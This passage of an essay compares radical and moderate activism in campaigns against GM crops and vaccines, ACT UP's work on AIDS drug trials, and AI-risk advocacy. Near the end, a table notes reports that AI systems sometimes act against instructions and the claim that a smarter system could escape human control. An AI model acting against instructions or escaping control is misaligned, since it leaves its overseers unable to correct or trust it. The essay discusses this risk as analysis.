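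The order of events makes it hard to give the raiders most of the credit. On 12 February 1997, France's prime minister, Alain Juppé, refused to let farmers plant a GM maize that the EU had just authorised. His own expert commission had judged the maize safe, and the commission's chairman resigned the day after the refusal. The first French crop raid was in June.

The moratorium became firmer in June 1999, when several governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU passed stricter rules. *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants* (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004) lists them as Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. Crop destruction was concentrated in Britain and France, so there had been little of it in four of these five countries. Britain, where there had been the most, was not among them.

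Opinion changed in much the same way. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33 to 51 percent in Britain and from 46 to 65 percent in France. In Greece, where activists had no comparable campaign in the fields, it rose from 51 to 81 percent. If the raids had been driving opinion, opposition should have risen more in Britain and France than in Greece. These figures can't rule out a backlash, though, because a backlash should show up as smaller rises than in most other countries, and the figures cover only three.

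Food scares better explain a change that happened across the continent. In March 1996, after years of reassurance, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (Gaskell, Stares and colleagues, 2010) attributes much of the 1990s crisis of confidence in technology and regulation to BSE and contaminated blood. The first large shipments of GM soya arrived from the United States later in 1996. Shoppers who had just learned that official assurances about beef were unreliable now heard similar assurances about soya.

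Britain's big supermarket chains then removed most of the market for GM crops. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, they took GM ingredients out of their own-brand food under pressure from lawful campaigns by environmental and consumer groups. Farmers had little reason to plant crops that supermarkets wouldn't buy, even if no one destroyed them.

### What the number of trials shows

Crop destruction should have affected the trials themselves most directly. Proposed trials across the EU did fall sharply. The European Commission's *GMO Field Trials in Europe and Worldwide* (2008) counts 264 notifications in 1997, 56 in 2002 and 111 in 2007. American trials didn't fall in the same way, and peaked at 1,141 in 2002.

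The table compares the Commission's figures for four countries with the earlier ones from Lheureux and Menrad. The later period is about half as long, and Spain requires a new notification every year, so only large differences mean much.

| Country | Crop destruction | Notifications, 1991–2001 | Notifications, late 2002–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Widespread | 209 | 6 |
| France | Widespread | Over 500 | 73 |
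| Italy | Much less | 272 | 6 |
| Spain | Very little | 180 | 162 |

Events in Italy and France weaken the case that raiders drove the companies out of Britain, which a comparison with Spain alone would suggest. Italy lost its trials just as completely as Britain without a comparable wave of raids, and its government was one of the five that had blocked approvals. France still had more notifications than any EU country except Spain, even though activists were destroying half of its trials each summer.

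Companies and researchers gave similar explanations when surveyed about why they had cancelled GM projects, according to CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials*. About 22 percent named legal uncertainty as the main reason, making it the most common answer, followed by low public acceptance and doubts about the market. The summary doesn't list vandalism, though a manager deciding where to plant would find it hard to separate vandalism from public hostility.

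The raids probably did more harm once other pressures had reduced the number of trials. If a crop needs three seasons of results and activists destroy half of the trials each year at random, a single site has only a one in eight chance of surviving all three. A large company can plant at many sites, but a university may have only one. The European Commission study found that many trials had ended after vandalism and suggested that smaller organisations would find the costs harder to bear. Research institutes' share of notifications fell from around half when new EU rules took effect in late 2002 to 15 percent in 2007, while large companies' share rose from about 35 percent in 2003 to almost 80 percent. Rising paperwork costs could also explain some of that change.

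In France, the raiders have a stronger claim to have ended GM crop research. The French seed company Limagrain announced in 2007 that it would give up GM research there if the destruction continued, and then moved its trials out of Europe. In 2008, activists destroyed all five of Monsanto's remaining French trials. Rice Today reports that most French specialists in GM crops gradually moved into other fields. Testbiotech (2024), a German institute critical of the technology, finds that applications for GM trials across the EU never recovered.

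Stopping experts from finishing their work can deprive a movement of evidence that would help it. In the British farm-scale trials, enough sites survived for scientists to publish results in October 2003. Fields of GM beet and spring oilseed rape had fewer weeds and insects than conventional fields, which meant less food for birds, while GM maize did better than conventional maize. This was the best evidence anyone had produced in the activists' favour, and they would have destroyed it if they had wrecked every site. After the results were published, the government refused to allow the beet and the rape. It was prepared to license the maize, but the manufacturer, Bayer, dropped it after months of protests, saying the conditions attached made the crop uneconomic.

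### Did the raids hurt lawful campaigners?

None of this gives a value for E, the change the radicals caused in support for the moderates. Nobody seems to have polled support for Britain's lawful anti-GM groups, such as Friends of the Earth, before and after a raid. The evidence about access to officials is better and comes mainly from France.

Moderate French groups, including Greenpeace France and several organic farming groups, supported the raiders of the Faucheurs volontaires. The movement's leaders nevertheless met a junior environment minister in July 2007, and GM crops then dominated a national consultation on the environment. The government suspended MON810's licence nine days after 16 activists, including Bové, began a hunger strike. The Confédération paysanne later helped draft amendments to the 2008 law on GM crops. When about a hundred people destroyed a GM crop trial that August,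 the government for the first time did not condemn the raid.

British campaigners worked together less closely. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth sent people to a strategy meeting with the direct-action groups in 1997, but didn't coordinate with the night raiders afterwards. The raid at Lyng annoyed other activists who had planned their own protest there, and some Greenpeace branches abroad thought it had compromised the organisation's commitment to nonviolence. The damage was to relations between allies. Officials in both countries still had good reason to keep listening to the campaigners, because most of the public agreed with them.

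The public did not turn against science either. Gaskell, Allansdottir and colleagues (2006) surveyed 25,000 people for *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005*. Among those with a settled view, 58 percent opposed GM food and 42 percent supported it. Yet trust in university and industry scientists had risen substantially since 1999, and six in ten people wanted governments to base decisions about technology on expert advice. The survey found no sign that opposition to GM food came from a wider disenchantment with science.

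People's reasons for avoiding GM food help to explain this. Most didn't see it as useful, and many thought it morally unacceptable. When the interviewers suggested reasons for buying it, approval by the authorities was one of the least convincing. A shopper who sees no benefit in GM food can reject it without relying on Pusztai's rat experiments, so a raid that discredited Pusztai wouldn't change her mind. The Confédération paysanne had meanwhile broadened its argument beyond health risks to include patents on seeds and corporate control of farming, which people can judge without a biologist. In that respect the movement depended little on experts of any kind.

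Later polls show no consistent relationship between raids and opinion. Scoop's *Research shows Euros more optimistic about biotech* reports that support for GM food rose in most EU countries between 1999 and 2002, except in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Britain, where scores of trials were damaged, was not among the exceptions. GMWatch's *Eurobarometer*, a campaign group's account of the 2010 survey, describes a decline in support since 1996, including a drop of 20 percent in five years in Spain, where raids were rare.

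### The field at Rothamsted

The clearest sign of a backlash came in 2012, after scientists changed their own tactics. Rothamsted Research, a publicly funded institute north of London, had planted wheat with an added gene that made it give off the alarm scent of aphids, hoping to repel the insects without insecticide. The group Take the Flour Back announced a picnic on 27 May, after which it would remove the crop in a "mass decontamination".

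The two months' notice gave the scientists time to respond. Times Higher Education's *Scientists appeal to cereal killers' reason* (2012) reports that eight of them published an open letter asking the protesters to reconsider before they destroyed years of work. They also made a video and offered a public debate, which the group declined. More than 6,000 people signed a petition supporting the scientists in little over a fortnight. The argument in the newspapers shifted from whether GM wheat was a good idea to whether it was right to destroy an experiment, and on that question the scientists had many more allies.

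About 150 protesters came to Rothamsted. *Lessons from Rothamsted* (Brooks, 2012) describes police helping the scientists defend the field, and nobody reached the wheat. In 2015 the institute reported that the wheat did not repel aphids outdoors.

This protest differed from the raids of the 1990s because it targeted a public laboratory instead of Monsanto, the crop was supposed to reduce the use of chemicals, and fears about eating GM food had faded. In *Sticky Tactics?*, Doherty and Hayes compare Rothamsted with similar protests against public research in France in 2010 and Belgium in 2011. Supporters of GM crops called Rothamsted a turning point. It went badly for Take the Flour Back, but there is no measure of whether lawful groups lost any support, and British farmers still didn't grow GM wheat.

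### Golden rice

In the Philippines, protesters attacked a crop with an even more appealing purpose. Golden rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. On 8 August 2013, about 400 protesters broke into a field trial in the Bicol region and uprooted the plants.

Scientists around the world condemned the raiders, and in 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to end its opposition to GM crops, and to golden rice in particular. The Philippine government approved the rice for eating in 2019 and for planting in 2021. By themselves, these events make the raid look like a failure that helped unite the experts against the movement.

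But lawful opponents, including Greenpeace and a network of farmers and scientists called Masipag, went to court. In April 2024, the Court of Appeals revoked the permit to plant golden rice, citing the lack of scientific certainty about its safety. The moderates didn't have to prove that the rice was harmful because the court thought doubt was enough, as the argument for an asymmetry predicts. Their win came 11 years after a raid that had appalled much of the scientific world. The raid may have made their task harder or had no effect, but it didn't prevent them from winning.

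### New rules for gene editing

Lawful action also decided how the EU first treated newer techniques, which can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. The Confédération paysanne, the union that had organised the first French raids, joined other groups in bringing a case to the EU's highest court. In 2018 the court ruled that plants made with these techniques fell under the strict GM rules, which was one of the movement's largest victories.

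The EU has now reversed much of it. On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament approved a regulation that divides the plants into two categories. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets them out:

- Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They escape most of the GM rules, though seed bags must carry a label. Plants that tolerate weedkiller or make a known insecticide can't qualify.
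- Category 2 covers plants with more extensive changes. They still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and full labelling, and national governments can ban farmers from growing them.

Organic farmers can't use either. The regulation came into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it will apply only after a two-year implementation period (Brunton, *EU approves New Genomic Techniques for plants*, 2026). England has also loosened its rules, and the campaign group Beyond GM has challenged them in the High Court (Leigh Day, *High Court to hear challenge over changes to regulation*, 2026).

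The new regulation probably wasn't a delayed punishment for crop destruction. The raids had mostly stopped years earlier because there was nothing left to raid, and supporters of the change cited drought, pests and competition with other countries. The strict rules for older kinds of GM crop also remain in place.

### Vaccines: blockades, threats and a shooting

The moderates in the anti-vaccine movement are groups such as Children's Health Defense. They use moderate methods, namely suing, lobbying and publishing, but their claims are as far from the expert consensus as anyone's.

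Protesters have sometimes gone much further. In August 2019, an activist shoved Richard Pan, a California state senator and paediatrician who had written a bill to tighten medical exemptions from school vaccinations. On 9 September, protesters blocked entrances to the state Capitol, and the governor signed the bill the same day. Four days later, a woman threw what looked like blood onto senators from the public gallery. The shove and the blockade didn't stop the law, but we can't say they caused it either, because the bill already had the votes.

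The largest blockade was in Canada, where truck drivers and their supporters occupied the centre of Ottawa in January 2022 to protest against vaccine requirements for drivers crossing the border and Covid rules in general. They stayed for about three weeks, while other protesters closed the busiest bridge to the United States for almost a week. In an Angus Reid poll that February, 72 percent of Canadians said the protesters should go home. During the same weeks, Alberta and Saskatchewan announced that they would end their vaccine passports. Both premiers denied that the protest was the reason, and other places were lifting restrictions as the winter wave of infections passed. The vaccine requirement at the border lasted until October.

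The tactics were unpopular, but policy moved partly in the protesters' direction, much as Haines thought could happen when officials want trouble to end. The poll didn't measure whether people thought less of lawful critics of the mandates after the protests.

Threats have affected officials more directly. Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, found that 57 percent of the American local health departments they surveyed had experienced harassment between March 2020 and January 2021. They also counted 222 officials who left their posts, about a third of them after harassment. Most of this anger was about masks and closures, because vaccines arrived only at the end of the period. But a threat, like the destruction of a field trial, can drive an expert out of the debate without persuading anyone that the expert is wrong.

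Americans became more accepting of threats against health officials during the pandemic. Topazian and colleagues (2022) found that the share who thought it was justified to threaten officials over pandemic restrictions rose from 15 percent in November 2020 to 21 percent the following summer.

On 8 August 2025, a 30-year-old man fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta from across the street. He killed a police officer, David Rose, and then himself. Investigators found writings expressing his discontent with Covid vaccines, and he had told people that one had made him ill and suicidal. He doesn't seem to have belonged to any organisation, so it is debatable whether he was part of the movement's radical flank. His attack would have horrified most people who doubt vaccines.

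### From protest to public office

By then, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a leading vaccine critic, was in charge of the agency. He had chaired Children's Health Defense before he ran for president, and he later endorsed Donald Trump. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, he told senators that he was in favour of safety and wasn't against vaccines. The Senate confirmed him as health secretary by 52 votes to 48.

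In June 2025, Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Their replacements included Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician who used to teach at Harvard, and Robert Malone, who did early research on the mRNA technology behind some Covid vaccines. Three days before the shooting, Kennedy's department cancelled nearly $500 million in mRNA vaccine projects.

After the shooting, some people connected the attacker with Kennedy, and more than 750 current and former health department employees signed a letter accusing him of endangering them by spreading false information. Kennedy kept his job and his policies, although this kind of association is supposed to damage moderates. By the end of August, the White House had fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who said she had refused to approve the new committee's advice in advance. In December, the committee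 voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. In January 2026, the CDC cut its vaccine recommendations for all children from 17 diseases to 11. Medical societies challenged the changes in court, and some states said they would follow other advice.

Vaccine critics gained more influence over American policy than ever before through an election and a president's favour. No blockade had achieved nearly as much. This supports using conventional politics, but it doesn't show that the radicals did no harm. Kennedy answered to Trump and a narrow Senate majority, so he could keep his post even if the shooting had turned many people against his cause.

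Polls from that autumn don't isolate the effect of the shooting. The health research group KFF found that about six in ten adults disapproved of Kennedy's handling of vaccine policy, but by then he had done a lot to provoke disapproval. Only half trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines, down from 63 percent two years earlier.

Before 2025, that fall in trust would have suited the critics. But they were now running the CDC and needed people to believe its advice, which may be partly why Kennedy looked for committee members with impressive careers. A movement that wins office by spreading doubt about experts then needs to be believed, just as its old opponents did. Any advantage of having little expert trust to lose may therefore last only while the movement is out of power.

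### Does the asymmetry hold?

No one can yet judge whether radical tactics do less harm to movements that oppose the expert consensus than to movements that rely on it. That comparison would need the effect of radicals on moderates in both kinds of movement, and nobody has measured it in the movements against GM crops or vaccines. In climate protest, where the movement has the experts on its side, experiments and surveys mostly found that moderate groups gained a little or lost nothing. If radicals do moderate climate groups so little harm, there isn't much room for moderate anti-GM groups to do better.

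The GM case does contradict the stronger claim that radical tactics must ruin any movement the public could dismiss as anti-science. French campaigners destroyed experiments for a decade and still helped write the law. But the French public already disliked GM food and saw no use for it, while vaccine critics had to argue against something most parents want for their children. Expert opposition was only one of many factors that could affect how each movement's protests turned out.

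The dam experiment could test the asymmetry with one change. Half of the participants would read that three engineers had called the dam unsafe and one had called it safe. The other half would read that three had called it safe and one unsafe. In both versions, the same radicals would blockade the sluice gates to get the reservoir drained. If the asymmetry is real, the blockade should reduce the number of signatures on the petition more when three engineers call the dam unsafe than when only one does.

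## Can radical activists gain expert authority themselves?

Activists in the American AIDS movement often both protested illegally and debated experts, whereas in the fight over nuclear power one group cross-examined the reactor engineers and another occupied the building site. Members of the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which started in New York in March 1987, staged illegal protests outside government buildings and then went inside to argue about statistics. Within a few years they had votes on the committees that planned drug trials.

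Few causes are more technical than ACT UP's campaign to change how researchers tested AIDS drugs. Saying how these drugs should be tested requires some virology and a fair amount of statistics, and most of the activists knew neither when they started. If radical tactics do special harm to causes that laypeople can't judge, ACT UP's tactics should have ruined its case.

Lay expertise is technical knowledge that people without qualifications acquire and that qualified experts come to take seriously. The sociologist Steven Epstein made the AIDS activists its best-known example. *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (Epstein, 1995) explains how they won scientists over, and his book *Impure Science* (1996) gives a longer history. He sympathised with the activists, but he also interviewed the scientists and officials they fought against.

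### Tombstones at the FDA

AIDS develops when the virus HIV destroys T cells, which the immune system needs to fight infections. In 1987 the only approved drug against the virus was AZT, which cost at least $8,000 a year and was so toxic that many patients couldn't take a full dose. ACT UP blamed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies can sell in the United States.

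On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground holding cardboard tombstones, one of which read "I got the placebo. R.I.P." Police arrested about 200 people. ACT UP had also written a 35-page handbook on how drug approval worked, so its members knew what they were protesting. Two weeks later, a few members met FDA officials. David Barr, a lawyer in the group, recalled that they had learned to pick about five issues for a meeting instead of reading forty demands.

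Faster approval was no use if there were hardly any drugs to approve, so the activists then turned to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most public AIDS research. More than 1,000 people demonstrated there in May 1990.

ACT UP's most unpopular protest came between these two. In December 1989, thousands of people gathered outside St Patrick's Cathedral in New York to protest against the Catholic Church's positions on condoms and abortion. Some went in and disrupted Mass, and one man crumbled a communion wafer. Even politicians who supported gay rights condemned them. Yet federal scientists kept meeting ACT UP's treatment activists and gave them more influence over the next few years. Nobody measured whether the cathedral protest lowered scientists' opinion of the activists, but the activists kept their access, whereas the three engineers might lose theirs at the dam-safety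 agency after a blockade.

### Learning the language

Mark Harrington had studied German culture at Harvard and was writing film scripts when he joined ACT UP, where he became one of the leading treatment activists. He stayed up one night listing the words he would have to learn, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other members. Iris Long, who had worked for 20 years as a pharmaceutical chemist, taught the beginners. In San Francisco, a colleague handed Brenda Lein a foot-high stack of papers about a single drug, and she read it about ten times before it made sense.

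The activists weren't experts at first. Douglas Richman, a virologist who ran AIDS trials, told Epstein that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in the first talk he heard Harrington give. But he said Harrington had since become an important contributor. Lein, who had a mohawk and seven earrings in one ear, found that researchers at meetings took her for an ignorant street protester until she started talking.

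This fits Hardwig's point that suspicion does less damage among people who can test an argument for themselves. A television viewer who disliked Lein's hair had little else to judge her by, but a virologist could judge whether her claims about a drug were right.

The Community Research Initiative, a group of patients and doctors in New York, went further and ran a trial. In May 1987 some activists asked Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute in charge of AIDS drug trials, to recommend inhaled pentamidine to prevent the pneumonia that killed many people with AIDS. Fauci refused because there was no evidence that it worked. The New York group then tested it through local doctors, as did a network of physicians in San Francisco. FDA staff inspected the New York group's methods and paperwork, and in 1989 the agency approved the treatment. According to Epstein, this was the first time it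 had approved a drug solely on evidence from community research. This success came from lawful methods, but it showed activists that officials would accept evidence from outside the universities if the records were in order.

### How the parallel track worked

Researchers test a new drug in stages. In Phase I trials, they look mainly for dangerous side effects in a small number of people. In Phase II, they look for signs that the drug works, often by comparing it with a placebo (a dummy pill) or an older drug, and in Phase III they usually repeat the comparison in more people. In the 1980s, joining a trial was often the only way to get an experimental drug, so people with AIDS joined in the hope of staying alive.

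Some patients then tried to make sure they got the drug. In the Phase II trial of AZT, patients in Miami opened their capsules and tasted the powder, because AZT was bitter and the placebo was sweet. When the manufacturer made the placebo bitter too, patients took their pills to chemists for testing. Others pooled their pills so everyone got at least some AZT.

If enough people do this, a trial can miss a real benefit. Suppose a drug would cut the death rate during a trial from 20 to 10 percent. If three in ten people in each group in effect get the other group's treatment, the death rate will be 13 percent in the drug group and 17 percent in the placebo group. The gap shrinks from ten points to four, and researchers would need about six times as many patients to detect it reliably.

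Ellen Cooper, who ran the FDA's antiviral division, thought that handing out untested drugs widely would be worse, because it could slow trials or stop them altogether. Patients who could get a drug from a doctor would have little reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo. Cooper sympathised with individual patients, but believed more people would benefit in the long run if the trials went ahead.

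Martin Delaney, who headed the San Francisco treatment group Project Inform, reversed this argument in a 1988 speech to infectious disease specialists. He told them that the restrictions were ruining their trials, because desperate people lied to get in, mixed their drugs and dropped out if they found they were on placebo. If patients could get the drug elsewhere, he argued, those who still volunteered would be more willing to follow the rules.

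Jim Eigo, who had a background in the arts, and other members of ACT UP in New York worked out a scheme called the parallel track. It would give a drug that had passed Phase I free to people who couldn't join the Phase II trial, perhaps because they lived too far away or didn't meet its entry rules, while the trial went on. At an AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, the playwright Larry Kramer, one of ACT UP's founders, discussed the plan with Fauci, whom he had publicly called an incompetent idiot. Fauci backed it that month. He said he no longer thought it necessary "to hold a gun to their heads" to get people into trials. The first drug he proposed for the parallel track was ddI, a Bristol-Myers drug related to AZT.

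Fauci was therefore arguing, as Delaney had, that the parallel track would protect the trials. The evidence for this was mixed. Paul Volberding, who led a later AZT trial with about 1,500 participants, said blood tests found very little sharing of the drug. But Fauci was also under heavy public pressure, and he said he had simply thought the parallel track was right. Scientists who felt they had to give something to the people outside could defend it at a research meeting, but they couldn't have defended an immediate end to placebos.

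Cooper's fear didn't come true for ddI, as researchers completed the first Phase II trial even after the FDA had licensed the drug. The scheme's weakness was that it relied on companies giving drugs away, perhaps years before they could sell them. Hoffmann-La Roche supplied ddC, another relative of AZT, only to patients whose doctors certified that both AZT and ddI had failed them. By late 1991, as many as 10,000 people may have been taking ddC from illegal laboratories instead.

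### Placebos, entry rules and T-cell counts

In 1988, ACT UP went to the FDA to demand that the agency declare placebo trials unethical. To the activists, these trials seemed to need patients to die in order to show whether a drug worked. In the first large AZT trial, 19 of the 137 people on the placebo had died by the time the researchers stopped it, compared with one of the 145 on AZT.

They softened this demand after getting to know the statisticians. David Byar of the National Cancer Institute, who later died of AIDS, persuaded some of them that using a placebo was occasionally the quickest way to get an answer patients needed. By 1991 Eigo accepted placebos in short trials that asked an important question.

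The statisticians learned from the activists too. Susan Ellenberg, the chief statistician for the government's AIDS trials, picked up ACT UP's treatment research agenda in Montreal, though she was nervous about approaching the men handing it out. She disagreed with much of it but kept finding sensible proposals and wondering why researchers weren't already following them. She took the agenda back to her colleagues and soon invited activists to their meetings.

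They agreed most easily about who could join a trial. Researchers liked to study similar patients who took no other medicines, but few people with AIDS met that description. One New York centre screened 150 people for a ddI trial and found three who qualified. Terry Sutton, an activist who was going blind from an infection, couldn't join a trial of one drug because he had already tried another.

Byar argued that many of these rules were unnecessary. If researchers assign the new drug at random, people who also take a pneumonia medicine will be split about evenly between the groups, so the medicine won't favour either one. A varied group also gives doctors a better idea of how a drug will work in their own patients. In October 1990, *The New England Journal of Medicine* published two articles recommending broader entry rules, one by Byar and other statisticians and one by a leading AIDS researcher.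 Byar's article also recommended that patients' organisations help plan trials.

The hardest argument was about how to judge whether a drug worked. Waiting to see which patients died took years, so activists wanted the FDA to use a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for the outcome patients care about. The obvious candidate was the number of T cells in the blood. But a drug can improve a marker without helping the patient. Officials pointed out that some drugs that corrected irregular heartbeats had tripled the risk of sudden cardiac death. An FDA advisory committee nevertheless endorsed T-cell counts in February 1991, and the agency approved ddI later that year. In June 1992 it approved ddC for use with AZT, on condition that further studies confirmed the benefit.

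By 1995, treatment activists were full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development and had representatives at the FDA's advisory meetings. Others sat on hospital ethics boards. The Community Constituency Group elected activists to the trial committees, and the NIH required the group's members to represent all the groups affected by HIV. Fauci said officials had expected activists to be useful in telling them "what would play in Peoria", meaning what ordinary patients would accept.

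### Who spoke for patients?

The activists who gained this influence were an unusual group. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP in New York, 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white and over a third had done some postgraduate study. Most didn't have HIV. Donald Abrams, a gay doctor who ran trials in San Francisco, asked what right they had to represent a community he also belonged to. Michelle Roland, an activist who later went to medical school, said in retrospect that she had represented only the people with AIDS who were activists.

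The trials weren't representative either. In 1989, Black and Latino people made up 42 percent of American adults with AIDS but 20 percent of participants in the government's trials. Activists pressed hard for the trials to enroll more people from these groups and more women, even though the activists' own spokespeople were unrepresentative.

Becoming experts also divided the activists. The sociologist Gilbert Elbaz, whom Epstein cites, saw a split in ACT UP between "lay expert" members and "lay lay" ones. Some members opposed meeting with officials, and some resented how much easier it was for white men to get into those meetings. Groups in several cities broke up. In New York, Harrington and other leading members of the treatment committee left in January 1992 to form the Treatment Action Group, which concentrated on research policy and chose its own members. People who could spend their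 evenings reading journals had an advantage in working on the science, and a mass meeting open to anybody was a poor place to settle the details of a trial.

### Doubts about faster approval

When the FDA was considering T-cell counts, Barr admitted that activists might find within a year that they had made a mistake. In 1993, two trials suggested that they had. The Concorde trial in Britain, Ireland and France followed 1,749 people who had HIV but no symptoms. Those who started AZT immediately had higher T-cell counts than those who waited until they fell ill, but they didn't live longer. After three years, 92 percent of those who started immediately were alive, compared with 94 percent of those who waited. In the other trial, which studied patients who had already taken AZT, adding ddC to AZT worked no better overall than AZT alone, but the FDA left ddC on the market.

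Some activists had already been moving towards stricter standards, because they wanted to know what worked and had gained little else from the fight over access. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group urged the FDA not to approve saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, before a larger trial. Other activists were furious and accused the group of abandoning people who would die waiting.

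The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 on the basis of laboratory markers. Doctors soon combined protease inhibitors with older drugs, and the American death rate from HIV fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. The doubters were right about T-cell counts and AZT, but many people could have died if the new drugs had been long delayed. Qualified scientists disagreed about these questions too, so it is unfair to treat the activists' mistakes as proof that laypeople should have stayed out.

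### Would the reforms have happened anyway?

According to *AIDS and Objectivity*, a review of Epstein's book in Issues in Science and Technology, the conflicts that began with AZT fundamentally changed how the FDA operates. But ACT UP wasn't the only cause. The FDA approved AZT on 20 March 1987, four days before ACT UP's first demonstration, after skipping Phase III. That same month it proposed to let more dying patients have unapproved drugs. It published rules for speeding up trials ten days after the protest at its headquarters, but a White House task force on deregulation had asked for them before the protest.

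Conservatives had wanted to weaken the FDA for years. The *Wall Street Journal* and the Heritage Foundation, a think tank, took the activists' side, and Delaney's organisation worked with a conservative policy group on one proposal. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), gives more weight to the FDA's earlier struggles over cancer drugs. Many of the trial methods activists promoted were already common in cancer research. Byar said colleagues had responded to his 1990 article by saying they knew all that, though he saw plenty of evidence that they weren't doing it.

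The epidemic would have put pressure on officials even without protests, but cancer killed far more Americans and cancer patients hadn't won similar seats. When women with breast cancer organised in 1991, one of them said that AIDS activists "showed us how to get through to the government". The National Research Council doubted in 1993 that AIDS had transformed American institutions. Yet Epstein quotes its report as saying that no other epidemic since randomised trials became standard had opened the trials' basic assumptions to such searching criticism.

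The role of officials and deregulators can explain much of the faster approval, but it explains less about the committee seats and the parallel track, which the activists designed themselves. It is harder to separate the effect of the protests from that of the activists' expertise. The demonstrations got officials to listen, and without them Harrington might have been another amateur writing to the NIH. No one measured whether ACT UP raised or lowered support for moderate AIDS organisations.

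### Why it is hard to copy

Like many other patients, people with AIDS had a direct stake in the research, which gave them a strong moral claim and a reason to read difficult papers. More unusually, gay neighbourhoods already had newspapers, political organisations and sympathetic doctors, so knowledge and plans spread quickly.

Scientists also needed the activists' cooperation. A trial fails if too few people join or if participants ignore the rules, and activists knew better than most researchers which trials patients would accept. Climate scientists, by contrast, can measure sea temperature without help from protesters. Plant scientists need activists to leave their fields alone, so activists can stop an experiment, but scientists have little reason to ask them how to design it.

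The activists' claims were fairly easy to check. A statistician could work through an argument about entry rules in an afternoon, and recruitment figures would show within months whether looser rules attracted more patients. Nobody can check a forecast of a rare reactor accident that quickly. The experts were also already divided, with some statisticians wanting the same changes, and both activists and experts wanted to find a drug that worked. Critics who want a vaccine withdrawn could learn as much immunology as these activists did, but they would not share a goal with the people who make it.

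ACT UP also asked the public to take very little on trust. Anyone could see that young men were dying and that the one approved drug was expensive and often made patients ill. The science of AIDS was as complex as any in this comparison, but the movement's main claim hardly depended on expert authority, and it took the claims that did directly to the experts. ACT UP's success is therefore evidence that radicals need not ruin a complicated cause, but it is much weaker evidence about a movement that must first persuade people, on the word of scientists, that a danger exists.

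## How far does the case about AI risk rest on expert authority?

ACT UP's members could point to friends who were dying, but people who warn that AI could destroy humanity are describing something that hasn't happened. Since 2023, they have relied heavily on the reputations of the scientists who agree with them. If radical tactics discredited those scientists, the warnings could become much less persuasive, unless the public has other reasons to believe them.

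### What a layperson can check

The usual argument has several steps, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Claim | What a layperson can check | What she has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people | Their announcements and spending | Very little |
| AI is improving quickly | What a chatbot can do now and couldn't do last year | Whether the progress will continue |
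| AI systems sometimes act against instructions | News of particular incidents | Why it happened and whether engineers can prevent it |
| A much smarter system could escape human control | The general idea | How likely it is |
| This could happen within a few years | Hardly anything | Companies' internal data and forecasts based on it |

PauseAI's defender, who thought the public didn't need the technical detail, was relying on the fourth claim. That claim is easy to grasp, but it only shows that a disaster is possible. A voter who accepts it could put the chance of disaster at one in ten or one in a million, and would want very different laws in each case.

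The claim about timing is the hardest to check. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems might take over the research that produces better AI systems, and so compress years of progress into months or less. Much depends on a number, r, which compares growth in research labour with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

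They cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed at those levels once AI did all the research, and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They couldn't settle, for example, whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent the acceleration. A better estimate of r requires figures on how companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Much of the data that would settle such questions exists only inside the companies, so computer scientists at universities have to take the companies' word for it almost as much as the general public does.

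### Four letters and a paper

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures. In *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, Hendrix (2023) named among the early signatories Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry. Hendrix also noted that Elon Musk funded and advised the institute. Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company the same year, which made it easy to question his motives.

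The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* two months later. In 22 words, its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no evidence and proposed no policy, so its force came almost entirely from who had signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* listed people who wrote the standard textbooks and three Turing Award winners, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. It also listed the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories who worked in AI.

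*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* reports that no AI company leader except Musk had supported the pause letter. Several then signed the statement that required no action from them, which suggests that campaigners can attract more prominent signatories by demanding less.

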